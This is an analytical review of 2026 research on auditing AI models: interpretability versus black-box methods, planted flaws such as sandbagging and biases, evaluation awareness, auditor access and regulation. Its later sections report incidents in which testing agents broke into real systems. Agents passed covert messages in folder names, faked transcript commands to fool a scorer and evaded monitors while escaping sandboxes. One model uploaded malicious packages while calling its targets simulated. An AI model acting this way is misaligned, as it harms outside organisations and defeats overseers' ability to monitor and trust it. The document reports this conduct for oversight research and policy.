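If an auditor can learn a model's flaw by asking the model, a tool that also reveals the flaw adds nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance how truthfully each model would explain its decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. They trained a third of the copies to give their true reasons and a third to give false ones, and gave the rest no training in giving reasons.

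An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others. In some runs it also saw the model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool. This is how often its predictions were right:

| Extra information | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
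| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when it gave true ones. When it did not, the best method was relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each part of the input pushes the model towards yes or no. Relevance patching added 4 or 5 points, and about 10 when the agent had seen only three decisions. Autoencoders and circuit tracing did not help.

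This seems to be because most of the tools detected which facts the model was reading about, not which ones it was using. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2 per cent or less for the autoencoder methods. An active feature for a car's colour tells an auditor that the prompt mentioned the colour, but not whether the model used it. Probes have the same weakness.

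*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the value of internal tools in auditing medical models depended on the flaw. The researchers planted three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit the 163 models in which the bias had taken hold. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias. Steering the model towards honesty made the audit slightly worse when the bias was towards aggressive treatment of young patients. Questioning alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that black-box methods work well as long as models explain themselves truthfully.

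Questioning can also work on systems that cannot explain their outputs, if they have few enough inputs. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test on models that predict death or disability from a short list of patient characteristics. The researchers fixed their judging rules before training any models. In eight models, they reversed the effect of one characteristic, such as age. A language model that could only submit patient data and see the predictions found seven of the eight reversals in all three of its attempts. It never found the eighth, which had the smallest average effect on the predictions it changed.

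### Planted flaws and natural ones

The most serious objection to these tests is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. Builders usually add the flaw at the end by briefly training the model on a single topic, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with the internal tools in some versions than in others, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to the next.

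The researchers also trained new models on conversations with the originals. These behaved much like the originals, but activation oracles identified the quirk only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent in the originals. The rate was about 11 per cent for models whose quirk had been part of a broad stage of ordinary training. The best results generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was added, and an auditor of a leading commercial model may not have a suitable one.

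In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) went further by studying models without planted problems. They looked for strange behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that picks a random number in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the mistake.

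They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also consult activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. Researchers had used all three kinds of tool successfully on planted flaws, but none of them improved Claude's predictions. The result was the same for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

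Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often shows up as something out of place. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, the word may be active inside it when nothing in the prompt mentions it. The cause of a natural mistake is more often in the prompt already, so an auditor learns nothing new from a tool that reports it. The auditor needs the link between the cause and the mistake. The natural language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

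They also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including Claude's unexpected replies in Russian and the rigged calculator. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Such guesses still need checking, but they weaken the evidence that investigators needed the autoencoder.

The study was limited to behaviours that an edit to the prompt could change, so anyone with access to the model could have tried the edit instead of predicting its effect. It also excluded steering and other interventions, because they would have come too close to running the experiment. The results are therefore discouraging for tools meant to explain an odd answer by reading activations. They are weaker evidence about whether such tools can find a hidden aim that affects many answers, which is closer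 to what Marks and colleagues planted.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so the models never had to reason about whether to do so. A model that worked out such a plan on its own might reveal the plan in its written reasoning or activations. Crude training can also damage a model in ways that hide the flaw. Wang and colleagues found that the models released with *Pando* had become worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, and one of the internal tools tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most ability.

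Builders can make planted flaws more realistic. Wang and colleagues propose checking that an altered model still knows as much as the original, converses as well and reasons in the same style, and that its activations do not give the flaw away on unrelated text. They also found a cheap way to undo some of the damage, which is to average the altered weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

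In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before but moved the model's medical knowledge and reasoning style back towards the original model's. Wang and colleagues concede that passing these checks does not prove a model is realistic, and that builders could learn to pass them without making their models realistic. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on flaws planted in many different ways, since nobody knows which way produces flaws most like natural ones.

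An unrealistic test can still be useful when a tool fails it. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that cannot recover a simple rule about ten labelled facts are unlikely to manage a real audit. This argument is good when the altered model is otherwise undamaged, though the damage that Wang and colleagues found may have caused some of the failures in Zhong's test. Success is harder to interpret, because a tool that caught 59 out of 59 planted flaws would have shown a sensitivity above 95 per cent only for flaws like those.

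A model may also learn to conceal what the tools look for, and an audit's sensitivity on planted flaws would then overstate how well the audit works. Taylor and colleagues did not test this, because their rules barred the builders from training models against internal detectors. They wanted to represent a developer who keeps such detectors out of training and uses them only for audits. This gives a model less opportunity to learn to evade the detectors, so a clean result is more trustworthy.

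## What outside auditors and regulators need

When a developer says it kept its detectors out of training, outsiders have only the developer's word for it. The same is true of most findings about a model's internals, because the company holds the weights, chooses the tests and writes the report. Regulators and customers can rely on such a finding only if someone with no stake in the result can check it.

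### From a company's finding to outside evidence

Suppose a company announces that its new model often recognises tests but behaves no better in them than in real use. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, a method Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour hardly rose. An outside auditor has to turn this into a claim that evidence could disprove. "Behaves no better" is too vague, so the claim would need to name the exact model, the scenarios and the behaviours that count as misbehaviour, and set a limit, such as a rise of less than 2 percentage points when the signs are suppressed.

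Companies have begun to set out their claims in a form that helps auditors and regulators. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) numbers the claims in its safety argument so that readers can see which evidence supports which conclusion. One claim is that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Four narrower claims support it. The report rates such misalignment "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "unlikely" given the company's alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" given each of two kinds of evidence about training.

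Four modest findings can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, and each finding halves them. If the findings are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5 per cent. If a single flaw makes two of the findings worthless, the odds fall only to 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw, since if models behave well only in tests, the assessments of both the current model and its predecessors might be wrong. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

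The auditor needs the model itself to check the claim about recognising tests, because a company's chart cannot show which scenarios the company left out. With access to weights and activations, the auditor can repeat the suppression, try other directions, and compare them with random ones. The auditor also has to confirm that this is the model the public will use. The company can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. If the released model has a different hash, the audit no longer covers it, even if the company only made a harmless late adjustment.

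Rerunning the company's code would catch programming errors but repeat all of the company's choices. A more independent auditor writes new scenarios, finds the signs of recognition by another method and decides beforehand which result would refute the claim. The company must not see the scenarios in advance, because it could train the model on them.

An auditor can conclude little from a negative result without knowing how often the method misses a real problem. Tests with planted problems measure this rate, but it is often unknown. In its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that many techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

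The people who act on an audit are seldom specialists, and Orgad and colleagues noted that policymakers need a summary of the whole system. They need to know what the auditor tested, what the auditor asked to see but could not, and how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. They do not need a list of features.

Finally, someone must decide in advance what will happen if the claim fails, such as a delay, a restriction on use, or a repair followed by another audit. In May, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the section relied on a survey of model use whose small sample and coarse questions made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR could publish this finding, but could not order anyone to act on it because it is not a regulator.

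### Why behaviour is becoming weaker evidence

Auditors could avoid most of this trouble if they could learn enough from a model's outputs. In May, AISI still thought that existing techniques largely worked. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a study based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warns that the techniques depend on properties of today's models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game evaluations. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

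A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the institute's test of how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it managed only problems that would take such a student 6 minutes. When a model solves a problem this way, an auditor has no written reasoning to check.

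The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, enclosed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated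 actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

In a test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. It did not necessarily conclude that it was, or act differently as a result. But the high rate makes it hard for auditors to tell whether the model behaves worse when it isn't thinking about tests. In 1,000 runs, they would have only about 40 in which the question did not come up. If the model misbehaved in 5 per cent of those, they would expect to see two cases, which is far too few to draw a conclusion.

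Evidence from inside a model can help show whether treating a situation as a test changed its behaviour. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models.

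Even so, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The audit makes the model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and more dangerous if the model takes suspected tests less seriously and breaks rules it would otherwise keep. To find out which, someone has to change the model's recognition of the test and measure the effect on its behaviour. An auditor who sees only the outputs can do this only indirectly, by making the test look more or less real.

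Explanations of internals are not ready to replace behavioural evidence. AISI's full May study, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), calls white-box methods a promising backstop, but judges that methods more advanced than simple tools like probes are too immature for broad use where safety is critical. Auditors may therefore lose some of their behavioural evidence before they have anything as good to replace it.

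### How much access an auditor needs

The usual case for deeper access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish three kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Testing behaviour on chosen prompts |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Searching directly for failures, testing explanations, training the model further |
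| Outside-the-box | Training methods, data, documents and internal test results | Finding out where problems may have come from and where to look |

A gradient measures how the output would change if each number in the input or the weights changed slightly. An auditor with only black-box access has to try prompts until one makes the model fail, whereas an auditor with gradients can work out which changes to a prompt would push the model towards failure. Further training can bring out abilities that a model hides, as it did for Cedar in the UK auditing game. Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box explanations can mislead and do little to help trace a fault to its source.

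*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and stresses its merits. Such access produces concrete evidence about the system, works for any design, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true in the narrow sense that the same input would produce the same range of outputs outside the audit. But real users send different inputs, and a model that can distinguish them from an auditor's may treat them differently. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access. Judging by AISI's figures, an audit of a frontier model's aims now seems to need more, while an audit of a loan-scoring system may not.

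Companies have serious reasons to resist giving auditors access to a model's weights, gradients and design details. Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, and a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards. Design details can help competitors. Gradients make jailbreaks easier to write, so a careless auditor could do harm even without losing the weights.

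Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can have white-box access without taking the weights away. The auditor could work on the company's premises, or use an interface that runs experiments on the company's computers and returns the results, with a contract forbidding disclosure. Working on site also avoids sending large amounts of activation data over the internet. If a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, stored at two bytes each, the activations take up 2 megabytes per token, or 20 gigabytes for a transcript of 10,000 tokens.

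Each arrangement has drawbacks for the auditor. An interface allows only the experiments its designers thought of, and the company can watch which ones the auditor runs. Auditors also need to keep their methods secret, because a detector is less trustworthy once the company can train against it. Auditors who want to reuse their methods therefore need a way to run them that the company cannot observe.

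### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that a company may give outsiders extensive access while little of the evidence reaches the public. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

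METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not what happens inside a model. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information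 that could speed up other AI developers.

Readers can still check a fair amount. They can see that scores on Anthropic's version of a public capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. They can also read a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so they know roughly where the gaps are.

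Readers cannot judge whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, even if they trust METR's honesty. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it, so another expert might have read it differently. A second team with the same access could publish its own estimate, and the public would learn from the size of the disagreement even without seeing the evidence.

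The access did affect what the public learned about safety. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the company's public account would have had much less reason to suspect this.

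The number of redactions in a report does not reliably show how much the public can check, because evidence that a company leaves out of the report never appears as a redaction. Anthropic's February report contains no specific redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal test suites and a staff survey. Redaction is also not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions it noted, no additional redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

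### What the rules require now

None of the main rules for advanced AI models requires a company to explain a model's internal workings. One EU rule requires an explanation of a decision, and the others mostly ask for testing, reporting or both:

| Rule | Explanation of internals | Explanation of a decision | Testing or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for the person affected | No |
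| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No | No | Testing and reporting |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Mainly reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Mainly reporting |
| White House accord | No | No | Internal controls and an outside auditor |

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", and of the main elements of the decision, from the organisation that used the system. A bank could tell an applicant that the system's score was decisive and that existing debts lowered it the most. It would not have to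 identify a feature or circuit inside the model, and it could often find the explanation by changing details in the application and seeing how the score changed.

The Act set this right to apply from 2 August 2026. EU institutions have since moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Those duties include making a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. Until makers have to do this, a bank may have trouble giving an applicant a good explanation.

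The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

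Developers can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Under the code, qualified independent outsiders should evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. The listed methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, so a developer can follow the code without explaining any of the model's internal mechanisms.

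The Commission can demand deeper access for its own evaluations, through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". Source code alone would be of limited use, since the program that runs a language model is fairly short and the model's behaviour comes from its weights. "Other technical means" seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, which would make this power the strongest legal route to white-box evidence among the rules compared here. However, it does not oblige the company to understand its model's internals.

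California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its most extensive requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. An explanation of the model's internals could help to establish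 that it was deceptive, but the law does not specify what evidence to use.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, and the state is creating an office to oversee them.

In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed to dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team, announce a timetable for technical controls and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", in the White House's words (quoted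 in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could therefore keep every dated promise about auditors by signing a contract. The dated commitments also don't set a level of access, a standard of proof or a penalty for failing an audit, so the contracts will matter more than the accord. AISI found that Mythos 5.2 nearly always considers whether it is in a test, which will be a problem for any auditor who is only allowed to send it prompts.

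### Regulating outcomes without explanations

Legislators may have been right not to require explanations. A regulator could limit the harm a system may cause, make its owner pay for any harm that occurs, and let the owner decide how to prevent it. Such a rule would not go out of date when interpretability methods change, and it would give companies no reason to produce explanations that merely sound plausible. Because today's methods are so unreliable, a legal duty to explain a frontier model's internals could easily lead to long documents that no regulator can check.

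This approach works best when harm is common enough to count, easy to notice and possible to compensate. Wrongly refused loans meet all three conditions. A regulator can compare refusals with later defaults, test the system on paired applications, and fine the bank, all without knowing how the model works.

Catastrophes meet none of these conditions. To be 95 per cent confident that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one use in a million, a regulator would need to observe about 3 million randomly chosen uses without a disaster. At that rate, a service with 10 billion uses could still cause nearly 10,000 disasters. Relying on liability after a disaster is no better, because a company may be unable to pay for the damage and nobody can compensate the dead. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.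 It caps fines for developers at $1 million per violation.

Defenders of regulating outcomes can reply that the regulator should look at harmful actions before they do damage. A monitor can block an attempt to copy the weights without an explanation of why the model made it. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such monitoring and control would be enough to prevent harm. The sandbox results weaken the case for relying on them alone, though the monitor still caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

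A regulator could instead ask for outcomes by default, and for explanations only where outcomes are not enough. EU law already takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, letting authorities demand source code only if they need it and tests and documents have proved insufficient. For a frontier model, a regulator might ask for an explanation when the model recognises tests in most runs. The developer would then have to measure how much that recognition changes the model's behaviour, and let an auditor repeat the measurement.

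Auditors who are not interpretability researchers would need tools they can use. In January 2026, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford set out a research agenda for building them. In the system Barez proposes, an expert such as a doctor asks why a model behaved as it did. Software turns the question into hypotheses about the model's internals, tests them by intervening on those internals, and explains the result in the expert's terms. The expert can then order a correction, and the software checks whether it worked. The expert does not have to learn how the network computes.

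Parts of this pipeline exist, but attempts to correct errors in medical triage have had poor results, which suggests that the last steps are the hardest. Each automated step can also add mistakes. If four steps each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently, the whole pipeline would work about 66 per cent of the time, and the doctor would see only a fluent final answer. Regulators would need error rates for the whole pipeline, measured with the kind of experts who will use it.

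Barez's agenda combines auditing with repair, which suits a hospital trying to improve its own model better than it suits a regulator. An auditor who orders a correction and then certifies the result is partly judging their own work. Financial auditors face rules against this kind of conflict. An AI auditor could avoid it the same way, by reporting the fault, leaving the repair to the developer and having a different team test the repaired model.

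## Explaining an incident after it happens

An auditor searches for faults that a model may not have, whereas investigators working after an incident know that something went wrong and have a record of at least part of it. They have to find out what happened, how to stop it, why the model did it, whether it will happen again, and whether other models would do it for the same reason.

Logs are often enough to establish what happened and how to stop it. A security team can see from network traffic which computers an agent reached, and can cut the connection without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Finding out why the model acted as it did is harder, because its written account may be wrong. Predicting whether it will happen again takes experiments on the model, and comparing models means repeating those experiments on each one. Evidence from inside a model could help with these questions,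 but it contributed little to the main investigations of 2026.

Those investigations followed incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations or people while being tested on their hacking skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed such incidents between July and September.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but let them fetch software packages through a service called Artifactory. The agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online, found Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed, and compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected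 suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day.

OpenAI's logs had contained earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using Artifactory to pass messages to each other, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the flaw they had used. These fixes closed one route but did not remove the agents' reason for looking for one. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were exchanging messages again by writing them into folder names.

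Outside investigators found much of that reason in text. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Neither source contains readings of the model's activations. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

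METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, for any of their tasks. But many had tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they needed a way to fool it. OpenAI had not actually implemented this check. OpenAI puts more weight on the motive of stealing answers, writing that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Both motives could have played a part, since hundreds of agents were involved over several days.

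The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because some agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such fakes in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though all were small in scale. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The text does not show why these models went to such lengths. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have contributed. The internal research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents could already use an unintended message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. Training may have rewarded it for doing so. Or any sufficiently persistent model might have behaved this way when given an impossible task. OpenAI could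 test this by giving the same tasks to a copy of the model saved before that period and to one trained without that access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents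 and no others as severe.

This is a claim of absence, so its value depends on the search's sensitivity, meaning the share of real incidents it would find. The search found all four known incidents, which shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its sensitivity is above 47 per cent. This bound assumes that the four incidents are independent and typical, but all of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

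The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2. Its task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database. Transcripts were enough to establish all this, and isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the incident.

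Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as the likely explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, it regretted having made "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

One rival explanation was that the model could not recognise a real system. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without its context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement after only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

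Anthropic also tested whether the stated belief drove the attack, by editing the transcript instead of the activations. The researchers returned to the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the internet was real, and let it continue. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but the share of runs in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of runs.

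Momentum may be part of the explanation. A reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

### What the internal readings added

Mythos 5 might still have known the internet was real and written the opposite. Transcripts are poor evidence of this, so Anthropic examined the model's activations using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

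When the model described its environment as simulated, the lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. For 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) in which the model called the environment simulated, the NLAs indicated that it was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout, while an NLA described a real Stripe page.

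Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right. The page was a Stripe page, so the NLA may have been describing it rather than a hidden belief of the model. NLAs also get many details wrong, and Anthropic reports no matched comparison for the 19 per cent.

The results were similar for an internal research model that had attacked another company's systems. 225 of the model's 300 answers indicated that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. NLAs gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, but in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic doesn't say how many answers were in this comparison group. If there were only 20, the chance of finding no signs would be more than one in three even if the underlying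 rate were the same.

The internal readings therefore did not rule out any of the main explanations. They made Anthropic somewhat more suspicious of the model's account, but the edited transcripts were already a better reason to doubt it. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but that experience did not prevent the mistake in July.

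Misleading reasoning can fool a monitor too. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the reasoning's premise that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### Similar attacks with different causes

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. It wrote that the website was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident with an official record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of runs in which the model accessed the site fell only from 69 to 67 per cent. A banner prohibiting access reduced it to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had lacked a clear statement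 that access was forbidden, whereas the main problem with Mythos 5 was that it explained away signs that its targets were real.

In the original transcript, the internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that point many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the original stop was weak evidence of good judgement.

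Replays also suggested a fix, without anyone having to look inside a model. The research model's target had shut down automatically partway through the task. When Anthropic gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it within four turns in every run that started from the shutdown. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its broken task eight times, but the command did not work. A working command might have prevented at least some of the harm.

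To see whether the behaviour might recur, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. In one, the only way to capture the flag was to go outside the permitted scope. In the other, the model could finish an ordinary coding task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. These are some of the results:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action to get the flag | Tried to leave the sandbox |
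|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

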